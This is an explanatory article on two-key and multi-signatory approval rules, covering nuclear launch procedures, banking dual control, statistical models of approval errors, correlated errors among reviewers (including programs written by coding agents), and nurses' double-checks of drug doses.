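# Multiple veto players and two-key approval for high-consequence decisions

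## What it means to require several approvals

Some organisations require two or more people, or two or more separate bodies, to agree before anyone can take or carry out their most dangerous decisions. The best-known example is the launch of an American land-based nuclear missile. In an underground control centre for the Minuteman missile, two officers check the order and then turn their launch keys in unison. The switches are twelve feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, so one person cannot turn both. The launch also needs a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. The Air Force still relies on pairs of officers, and it demonstrated the procedure to journalists in California in February 2025 (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

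The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. As long as the keys stay in separate hands, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons, and they wanted programmers to build the same principle into computers.

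A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, a term from the political scientist Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). A signatory, or keyholder, is a person or body whose approval an action needs. Most signatories are veto players over what they sign, but not necessarily over the final outcome. For example, either officer in a missile crew can keep the crew from casting its vote to launch by leaving a key unturned. But the crew as a whole cannot block an authorised launch, because other crews can override it, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

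The two-person rule forbids anyone to perform a critical operation, or have access to it, alone. Under the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapons safety, personnel must report a violation whenever a lone individual in a restricted zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering took place. Dual control, or the four-eyes principle, is the civilian form of the rule. In a bank, for example, one employee prepares a payment and another must approve it. A committee, by contrast, decides by vote and can usually act even when a minority objects.

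All these arrangements can fail in two ways. A false approval lets through a proposal that someone should have stopped, and a false rejection stops one that should have gone through. For a missile force, a false approval is a launch without a valid order, and a false rejection is a valid order that nobody carries out. Nuclear strategists call this the always/never dilemma. According to War on the Rocks, a state that cares most about "always", meaning that valid orders are always carried out, may end up accepting a greater risk of unauthorised use.

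### Mistakes, misconduct and interests

People give three reasons for requiring a second approval, often without distinguishing them: to catch honest mistakes, to prevent misconduct by one person, and to give different interests a say. Citibank, in a leaflet for business customers, lists the first two separately. A checker may spot a mistyped account number, and the need for a checker may deter an employee who is tempted to steal. The Air Force combines the two when it describes its rule as a guard against an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A country that requires two chambers to pass a law does so partly for the third reason.

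What the second person needs depends on the purpose of the approval. Someone checking for mistakes has to understand the work and examine it, so the Air Force requires both members of a team to know the task and to be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Someone guarding against theft or sabotage may need little expertise but must be independent of the first person and hard to bribe or bully. Someone representing an interest must have a different interest from the first person's, so a French president from the same majority as parliament adds very little beyond a signature to a government decree.

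An approval rule can work for one purpose and fail badly for another. Ross Anderson, a security engineer who worked in and advised banks for years, gives an example in his textbook chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*. Before electronic payment networks, banks authenticated telegraphed payment orders with a short code that a clerk worked out from secret tables. Having a second clerk check the calculation would presumably catch arithmetic errors, but it also gave a second person access to the tables, and either clerk could work out a valid code for a forged order. Anderson concluded that, as a defence against fraud, the extra check "doubled the risk rather than reducing it".

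The opposite failure, in which a control stops theft but misses accidents, is just as common. Banks record each transaction twice, as a credit in one ledger and a debit in another. Different clerks keep the ledgers, so a clerk who wants to invent money needs an accomplice. This is a strong control on theft, but if a payment accidentally goes to the wrong customer, the books still balance and the control does not catch the error.

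When the purpose of requiring several approvals is to give interests a say, the terms "false approval" and "false rejection" are harder to apply. There may be no fact about whether a senate was right to block a bill, whereas there is one about which account number a customer meant. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, wrote that whether observers like institutions that make the status quo hard to change depends on whether they like the status quo. He called this a tautology that people ignore surprisingly often.

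### Four designs

The missile crew is a case of simultaneous concurrence, in which two or more people must act together and none of them can act alone. A bank vault that needs both a key and a combination works the same way if one employee has the key and another knows the combination. Anderson's main civilian example is the letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover the losses on another bank's loan. The lender watches the account while the guarantor's money is at risk, so a dishonest borrower who gets a guarantee corruptly can take his time, and the guarantor learns of the fraud only after he has gone. Anderson's rule of thumb is that a bank should put its effort into prevention, such as dual control, where detection may take months or years and recovery is hard. Where theft is easy but quick to discover, as with a cashier's drawer, counting the money every day is enough.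 By that reasoning, a nuclear launch is the extreme case for prevention, because nobody can recover a launched missile.

In sequential sign-off, different people handle the same transaction at different points. A manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and an accounts manager signs the cheque. Bankers call this segregation of duties, and BankersOnline, a trade site, warns that people often confuse it with dual control. One advantage is that the later clerks see evidence, such as the delivered goods, that the first manager did not have. The delay between steps is a weakness. Someone has to track half-approved transactions and get them to the next approver before it is too late, and people may change jobs in the meantime. Anderson imagines an accountant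 who prepares a large transfer today, becomes a manager tomorrow, and approves it himself. A bank can forbid managers to confirm payments they created, but a real bank needs many such rules, and someone has to check them for loopholes.

A committee vote requires several approvals without giving any particular member a veto. Tsebelis illustrates this with a parliament of five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. Under majority rule, any three can pass a law, so no party is indispensable. If three of them form a stable coalition, each becomes a veto player, although the voting rule has not changed.

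In 1979, the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented a way to build this kind of flexible threshold into a lock. Anderson explains it in a later chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, with an imaginary rule that any two cabinet ministers may arm a weapon if the prime minister is dead. The designer marks the unlocking code as a point on an axis, draws a random line through it, and gives each minister a different point on the line. One minister's point doesn't reveal the code, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but any two ministers can combine their points to find the line and see where it crosses the axis. Two ministers can therefore act even if another is ill or unreachable, but a minister who has lost his mind cannot act alone.

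The weakest design is an adviser who can object but not block. The American secretary of defense does not have to approve a presidential order to use nuclear weapons, although many people believe otherwise. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out that the two-person rule does not apply to the order itself. A secretary who has the chance to object may persuade the president to correct a mistake, but objecting offers much less protection against a president who has decided not to listen.

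An organisation's written rules usually make clear which of these designs it has chosen, but its practice may not. Anderson observed that helpful subordinates and authoritarian managers can both cause dual control to fail, leaving the second signatory as an adviser at most. Technology can also cause this failure. When Californian banks adopted high-speed machines for processing cheques, they began to honour cheques with one signature even if the words "Two Signatures Required" were on the cheque.

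### Origins

The banking form is by far the oldest. In the ancient Middle East, a warehouse keeper who returned a farmer's stored grain broke the seal on the record in front of a witness, and Anderson suggests that this may be the oldest known security protocol. Double-entry bookkeeping followed in the Middle Ages, with surviving records from Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo. It spread because trading businesses had grown too large for one family to run. Owners had to hire managers whom they could not watch closely, and splitting the books between clerks meant that most frauds needed at least two people. Swiss banks still have two managers sign almost everything. American banks are more relaxed, though American law requires two people in some cases. *12 CFR 150.230* (2011), for example, requires joint custody by at least two officers or employees for assets that an institution holds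 in trust.

Two-person control of nuclear weapons dates from the early Cold War. At first the American authorities kept each bomb's core in a vault, apart from the rest of the weapon, and computer.rip (2023), a blog on the history of technology, describes mechanical locks that enforced two-man policies there. This separation ended with the sealed warheads that arrived in 1957, which the Air Force stored fully assembled at its bases. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND think tank, studied the danger of an unauthorised detonation in 1958. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* reproduces his later recollection that one airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon alone, and that his study recommended two people at all critical controls, along with coded locks. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the two-man rule for firing weapons to the late 1950s and the fitting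 of coded locks to 1962.

The idea that two legislative chambers check each other goes back at least to Montesquieu. By the 1990s, political scientists were separately debating presidential versus parliamentary systems, one chamber versus two, and two parties versus many. Tsebelis wanted one measure for all of them, and in 1995 he proposed counting the actors who must agree before policy can change.

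### The trade-off

Suppose an organisation adds a second signatory and the first judges proposals exactly as before. The second can block proposals that the first would have approved, but cannot secure approval for any that the first would have rejected. Some of the blocked proposals will be reckless and some will be sound, so false approvals fall and false rejections rise.

Requiring several approvals can prevent a disastrous mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an aircraft carrier. In Anderson's account, Savitsky needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The same rule would also have let Arkhipov stop the torpedo if war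 had begun, and a navy that adopts the rule has to accept that risk.

Delay and deadlock are the more everyday problems. Citibank's leaflet includes, among its common questions, what happens if an approver is busy, on holiday or off sick. In larger bodies the delays last longer. For years the member governments of what became the European Union made decisions by unanimity, so each of them was a veto player. The Single European Act, a treaty that came into force in 1987, let them decide many matters by qualified majority. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within about five years. Tsebelis attributes this to the change in the voting rule, which was probably a large part of the reason, although governments willing to give up their vetoes must also have wanted the market.

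Another assumption, that the first signatory goes on judging as before, may well be false. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. If five checkers each independently overlook an error one time in ten, all five should overlook it only once in 100,000 times. At Minot Air Force Base the storage handlers had an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not wait for the handlers to finish, and did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real. Nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live missiles. Anderson's explanation, that people rely on others and slack off, is plausible. But he also reports that the airmen had replaced the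 official procedure with their own informal checklist, which may have caused more than one of the five checks to fail.

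## What a second approval does to mistakes of both kinds

In the early 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared market economies with centrally planned ones. They assumed that everyone makes mistakes, whereas economists had mostly assumed that managers choose the right projects, and they studied how mistakes add up under different arrangements. In a market, an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another, while in a bureaucracy a project may need approval at every level. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) presents the simplest version of their model, which has only two reviewers and so also describes a two-key rule.

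Every proposal in the model is either good or bad. A reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. Reviewers have some skill, so p1 is larger than p2, but they are not perfect, so p1 is below 1 and p2 is above 0. The two reviewers are equally skilled and make their mistakes independently. They tell each other only "yes" or "no".

Suppose each of two reviewers independently approves a good proposal with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. If both must approve, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a good proposal passes with probability p1² and a bad one with probability p2². If either can approve alone, which they call a polyarchy, a proposal fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability p1(2 − p1) and a bad one with probability p2(2 − p2).

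Suppose that p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.2, and that 100 of every 1,000 proposals are bad.

| Rule | Chance of approving a good proposal | Chance of approving a bad one | Good approved, of 900 | Bad approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 810 | 20 |
| Both must approve | 0.81 | 0.04 | 729 | 4 |
| Either can approve | 0.99 | 0.36 | 891 | 36 |

Adding a second required approval to the first cuts false approvals from 20 to 4. It also raises false rejections from 90 to 171.

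### When the second approval pays

In the example, the second reviewer stops 16 bad proposals and 81 good ones. This is worthwhile only if 16 bad approvals cost more than 81 good ones bring in, so a bad approval has to cost more than about five times what a good one yields. In general, if a fraction α of proposals are good, a good approval yields x1 and a bad one costs x2, the second approval pays when

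(1 − α) · x2 · p2(1 − p2) > α · x1 · p1(1 − p1).

In the example, the comparison is between 0.1 × 0.16 and 0.9 × 0.09, each multiplied by the amount at stake. Sah and Stiglitz derived the condition by comparing "both" with "either", but it also determines whether "both" is better than a single reviewer, because a single reviewer's results lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. If reviews were free, a single reviewer would therefore never be the best of the three arrangements, except in a tie.

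They explain the condition by imagining that both reviewers examine every proposal. The choice of rule then matters only when the reviewers disagree. In the example, they disagree about 162 good proposals and 32 bad ones, so a proposal with a split vote is still about five times as likely to be good as bad. An organisation that would go ahead at those odds has no reason to require the second approval.

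The answer is very sensitive to the share of bad proposals. With the same reviewers, the break-even loss changes as follows.

| Share of proposals that are bad | The second approval pays if a bad approval costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 times the gain from a good one |
| 10% | 5 times |
| 1% | 56 times |
| 0.1% | 560 times |
| 0.01% | 5,600 times |

When bad proposals are rare, the second reviewer has few to catch but still blocks good ones at the same rate. Their rarity is therefore a reason not to require a second approval, and only the size of the possible loss can outweigh it. The possible loss is plainly large enough for a missile launch, but probably not for most of what an organisation approves in a week.

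The size of the loss matters just as much. In the 10% case, if a good approval gains 1 and a bad one loses 20, then 1,000 proposals produce a net gain of 410 with one reviewer and 649 with two. If a bad approval loses 100, one reviewer produces a net loss of 1,190, while two still produce a net gain of 329. A third required approval is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad approval is more than about 23 times the gain from a good one, and a fourth only if it is more than about 103 times. The loss needed to justify each extra signatory is 4.5 times that for the previous one, because a much smaller share of the proposals that reach the extra signatory are bad.

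A second approval helps more when reviewers are lenient than when they are strict. If reviewers approved 99% of good proposals instead of 90%, a second approval would block very few good ones, and the break-even loss in the 10% case would fall from 5 times the gain to about 0.6 times. Sah and Stiglitz show that when the total value of the good proposals equals the total loss from the bad ones, a second approval improves results if a reviewer is more likely to approve a bad proposal than to reject a good one.

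All this assumes a fixed set of proposals, which may not be the case. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, point out that people try to propose things that will be approved. In the example, a good proposal is 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to win approval from one reviewer, and about 20 times as likely to win it from two. If proposers gain only from approval, requiring a second one gives them more reason to submit good proposals, and some of the benefit will come from people not submitting bad ones.

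### How many votes a committee should need

If a committee has n members and needs at least k approvals, the chance that a proposal passes is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j),

where p is p1 for a good proposal and p2 for a bad one, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For five reviewers like those in the example, with 10% of proposals bad, the results are:

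| Votes needed, of 5 | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Best rule if a bad approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.95% | 26.3% | 0.01 to 0.36 times the gain from a good one |
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 0.36 to 13 times |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% | 13 to 460 times |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 460 to 16,600 times |

Above 16,600 times, the committee should approve nothing, because even five approvals are not enough evidence.

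The last column applies a condition from *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988). Each "yes" multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by p1/p2, which is 4.5 here. Each "no" divides the odds by (1 − p2)/(1 − p1), which is 8. Proposals start with odds of 9 to 1, so four approvals and one rejection bring them to about 460 to 1. The committee should accept a vote of four to one as long as the loss from a bad approval is less than about 460 times the gain from a good one. The best k is the smallest number of approvals that brings the odds above the ratio of that loss to that gain.

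Unanimity therefore suits fewer cases than people might expect. A five-member committee that requires unanimity will reject 41% of good proposals. If it lets one member dissent, it will reject 8% of them and still approve fewer than one bad proposal in a hundred. The four-of-five rule also leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than requiring two reviewers to agree, though it needs three more people.

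Sah and Stiglitz prove several general results about the best k. A committee should require more votes when the proposals are worse. A larger committee should also require more votes, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. A simple majority is best if reviewers are equally prone to both errors and approving everything without review would break even. If reviewers are equally prone to both errors but approving everything would produce a gain or a loss, the best rule moves towards a majority as the committee grows or its members become more skilled.

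### Reducing both errors

An organisation can also combine the two-reviewer rules. For example, it could have two pairs of reviewers, require both members of a pair to agree, and accept approval from either pair. A good proposal would then pass with probability 1 − (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.96, and a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.04)², or about 0.08. A single reviewer would pass them with probabilities 0.90 and 0.20, so the combined rule reduces both kinds of error.

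This works because a pair rejects almost all the bad proposals but also rejects many good ones. The other pair then reviews every rejected proposal and approves most of the good ones and very few of the bad. An organisation gets the same result if it lets people resubmit a rejected proposal once to a new pair. The Minuteman force is structured similarly because a launch needs both officers in a crew but does not depend on any particular crew.

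An organisation can repeat this arrangement by treating the group of four as a single reviewer and combining four such groups. The sixteen reviewers would approve 99.5% of good proposals and 1.2% of bad ones, and with enough layers the errors almost disappear. The mathematics comes from a theorem by Moore and Shannon about building reliable electrical networks out of unreliable relays. Sah and Stiglitz add that the layers are not essential, because an ordinary committee also approaches perfection as it grows, provided that the required share of votes lies between p2 and p1. Four reviewers who need three votes would approve 95% of good proposals and 3% of bad ones, which is better than the two pairs for most dangerous decisions.

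Real organisations are surprisingly simple, given that a more complicated design can nearly always do at least as well on paper. One tentative explanation is that a design tuned to one mix of proposals may do badly when the mix changes. The calculations hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently.

### The cost of reviewing

In the model, the cost of reviewers' time prevents perfect decisions. If two people each review all 1,000 proposals at the same time, they carry out 2,000 reviews. If they work in sequence and both must approve, the second reviews only the 830 proposals that the first approved, for a total of 1,830 reviews. If one approval is enough, the second reviews only the 170 that the first rejected, for a total of 1,170.

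These costs raise the break-even point. Suppose each review costs 5% of the gain from a good approval. The second reviewer's 830 reviews then cost as much as 41.5 good approvals bring in, on top of the 81 good proposals that the organisation loses. The loss from a bad approval must now be 7.7 times the gain from a good one, instead of 5 times, before the second approval is worthwhile. Sah and Stiglitz find that more expensive reviewers justify a committee with fewer members and a lower k, and that the number of members falls faster than k.

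Working in sequence saves labour, but where delay is costly, a committee whose members all review at once may be the better choice.

### Testing the model

In *Context and Aggregation* (2021), Christensen, Dahl and colleagues tested the two-reviewer model in a laboratory. Participants decided whether to accept each of a series of pictures showing a red circle on a line. Accepting a picture earned or lost them a point depending on the circle's size and position, and they had to learn the pattern from experience. After 100 practice pictures, 18 people judged 200 more alone, and 16 pairs judged them under a rule that both members had to accept. The researchers analysed the last 50 pictures.

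People working alone accepted 11.4% of bad pictures and rejected 15.0% of good ones. If two such people had erred independently, they would as a pair have accepted 1.3% of bad pictures and rejected 28% of good ones. The actual pairs accepted 7.3% and rejected 29.4%. False rejections rose about as much as expected, but false approvals fell by only about two-fifths of the expected amount. Gains and losses were equal in this task, so the second reviewer did more harm than good, and the share of correct decisions fell from 87% to 82%.

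Part of the explanation is that participants in pairs became more lenient and less able to tell good pictures from bad. Borderline pictures are presumably hard for everyone too, so two people will often misjudge the same ones. The change in leniency seems to extend beyond judging coloured circles. Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, asked business students to vote on nine start-ups as if they were venture capitalists. Students voted for 3.9 start-ups on average when their team needed two "yes" votes to invest, compared with 2.9 when one vote was enough. So p1 and p2 depend partly on the approval rule, and the simple model ignores this.

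The main evidence from outside the laboratory is *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012), a study of 153,457 decisions to buy stocks by 609 American mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into three groups. A single manager ran 324 funds, a team that had to agree ran 233, and in the other 52 several managers could each buy stocks alone.

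Investment funds are useful for this purpose because researchers can see what the funds turned down. Csaszar treated every stock listed in a fund's last seven quarterly reports as one the fund could have bought. He counted a purchase as a mistake if the stock did worse than the average of that group over the next quarter, and a failure to buy as a mistake if the stock did at least as well as the average. To allow for differences between funds, he scored each fund against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same stocks.

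The two extremes differed in the direction that the model predicts. Funds whose managers could act alone bought about 26 stocks a quarter, against 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The first group scored 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations lower on missed opportunities and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on bad purchases. Csaszar estimates that improving one kind of error by 0.15 standard deviations, with nothing else changed, would raise an annual return of 10% to 11.3%. But the two effects cancelled out, and none of the three structures made fewer mistakes overall. His regressions, including the controls for size and type of fund, explained at most 2.4% of the variation in either error. He had expected something like this, because stock prices are hard to predict.

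For anyone deciding whether to add a second approval, the most relevant comparison is between a single manager and a team that must agree. Those differences were in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance. The measurements also have problems. When Morningstar named several managers but did not say how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. Because he compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size, his scores leave out the model's most direct effect, that a stricter rule approves less. A fund that misses few winners and buys many losers, for its size, may simply prefer volatile stocks. Csaszar considers hidden differences of this kind unlikely, partly because structure had no effect on decisions to sell, which funds often make semi-automatically.

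The study is therefore modest evidence for the direction of the trade-off, but very weak evidence of its size when one mistake could be catastrophic. For a fund, missing a dollar of profit is as bad as losing a dollar, whereas the case for two keys depends on false approvals being far worse than false rejections. Funds also make thousands of decisions and learn the results within months. An organisation that considers 100 proposals a year, of which one in 10,000 would be disastrous, will receive a disastrous one about once a century. It can learn from experience how many good proposals its second signatory blocks, but it will have to guess p2.

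## How shared errors shrink the gain

Two reviewers who rely on the same misleading test results are likely to make the same mistake, and pressure from a common boss can have the same effect. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r. It is 0 when one reviewer's mistakes are no help in predicting the other's, and 1 when the two always err together. If each reviewer wrongly approves a bad proposal with probability e, both do so with probability

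e² + r · e(1 − e).

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. If e is 0.2, two independent reviewers will both approve 4 of every 100 bad proposals. At a correlation of 0.5 they both approve 12, and at a correlation of 1 they both approve 20, as many as one reviewer would alone.

A second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of r with the first's stops only a fraction 1 − r of the bad proposals that an independent one would. The same goes for good proposals, if the reviewers' errors on those are equally correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a second reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 stops 8 bad proposals instead of 16, and about 40 good ones instead of 81. The break-even loss is still about five times the gain from a good approval, because the benefit and the harm have both halved. But the second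 reviewer still takes just as long. If each review costs 5% of the gain from a good approval, the break-even loss is 7.7 times the gain with an independent reviewer, 10.3 times at a correlation of 0.5, and 31 times at 0.9.

The trade-off is worse if reviewers share their errors only on bad proposals. A persuasive but false safety argument might fool both of them, while each rejects good proposals for different reasons. The pairs who judged pictures for Christensen and colleagues showed nearly this pattern. They made false approvals about as often as a correlation of 0.6 would produce and false rejections about as often as independence would produce, although greater leniency explains part of the difference.

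Shared errors matter most when errors are rare, which is when people are most inclined to trust a second key.

| Chance that one reviewer wrongly approves | Both, r = 0 | Both, r = 0.1 | Both, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

If two reviewers each err one time in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes a joint error about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. An organisation that estimates the joint error rate by multiplying the individual rates can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, even if it has measured each reviewer's accuracy perfectly.

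*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for two reviewers whose error rates may differ. The chance that both err is e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. This chance can't exceed the better reviewer's error rate. If one reviewer errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, both err 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time at worst.

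### Ladha's extension of the jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785, concerns a group voting on a question with a right answer. If the members err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992, in the *American Journal of Political Science*, that the theorem can survive some correlation, provided that the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. The reason is in the variance of the share of votes that are correct. For n voters who are each right with probability p, and whose average correlation is r, that variance is

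p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

When the correlation between votes, r, is 0, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The share settles at p, the voters' average accuracy, so the majority is almost certainly right if p is above one half. When r is positive, the variance cannot fall below r · p(1 − p), however many voters join. A large group is still sure to do better than its average member if r is below ((p − 0.5)/p)², which is about 0.03 when p is 60%, 0.14 when it is 80% and 0.20 when it is 90%. These limits are cautious because they allow for the worst possible pattern of correlation, and many groups with a higher r will still do better than their average member.

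Which reviewers share errors can matter as much as how often reviewers share errors on average. Suppose that five of nine reviewers trained together and always vote alike, the other four are independent, and everyone is right 80% of the time. The five decide every majority vote, so the majority is right 80% of the time. If the organisation counts the five as one vote, it has five independent votes, and their majority is right 94% of the time.

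Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended the theorem to more general kinds of dependence. Like Condorcet, they assumed that people vote as their own information suggests rather than strategically.

### The nuclear engineers' version

Engineers who estimate accident risk at nuclear plants need to know how likely a second checker is to miss something the first missed. The standard method comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final version 1983). The analyst starts with N, the probability that the second checker would fail if the two were independent, and raises it the more the second depends on the first. The table uses an N of 0.05 and assumes that the first checker also fails 5% of the time.

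| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | With N = 0.05 | Chance that both fail | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 0.49% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 1 |

The last column follows from the correlation formula. If the first of two equally reliable reviewers errs, the second errs with probability e + r(1 − e). All five of the handbook's formulas have this form, so its levels of dependence are five values of r.

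Even a checker who never failed alone, with an N of 0, would miss 5%, 14% or 50% of the first checker's errors under low, moderate or high dependence. In this model, better training for the second checker can't reduce joint failures below that floor; only reducing dependence can. The fractions look more like conventions than measurements, though, and the choice of level depends largely on the analyst's judgement. A newer procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is meant to constrain that judgement. Analysts must first identify the relationships that could link two failures, and they estimate a degree of dependence only if the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent.

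### Programs written separately

The classic experiment on shared errors tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The method is expected to be very reliable because separately written programs are assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

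Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by measuring an angle, but checked for only one of the two angles that would show it.

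Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. They did not blame the written requirements, which an earlier project had helped to debug. They also suggested that testing catches the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, an organisation that screens its proposals well should expect the remaining errors to be more correlated than the ones it has removed.

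The experiment was limited to one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

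Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original requirements and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It occurred in all three programming languages and with several companies' models.

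Redundancy still helped a lot. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

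Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is five milligrams of morphine", and the second checks whether that seems right. Hearing the answer first can lead the second nurse to repeat the first nurse's mistake.

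Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether checks were independent or primed. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to show that double-checking works. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks.

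A study at a children's hospital in Sydney found that nurses rarely double-checked doses independently, even though hospital policy required it for many doses and explained how to do it. Observers followed 298 nurses while they gave 5,140 doses in 2016. Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent double-check, 36 (1%) received one. Another 3,296 received a primed check, in which the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules. Because only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double-check, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

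Primed checks sometimes seemed to help. For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a check, and they asked for one on 416. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, yet there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gets a more serious check than one who is complying with a rule. But this was not an experiment, and the doses nurses chose to have checked may have differed in other ways.

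The trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) put 82 nurses through simulated shifts with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, and each had missed errors as often as a nurse working alone, pairs would have caught about 89%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses, the level that Swain and Guttmann called high dependence.

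That average combines two groups with very different results. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of the errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% that independence would give. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Correlated errors alone cannot make a pair worse than a single checker, so if the drop was real, these nurses must have checked less carefully when paired. The trial found signs of reduced effort.

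A second check also fails if it skips the step that went wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught when they double-checked, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses did check the incorrect step but missed the mistake.

### AI models as reviewers

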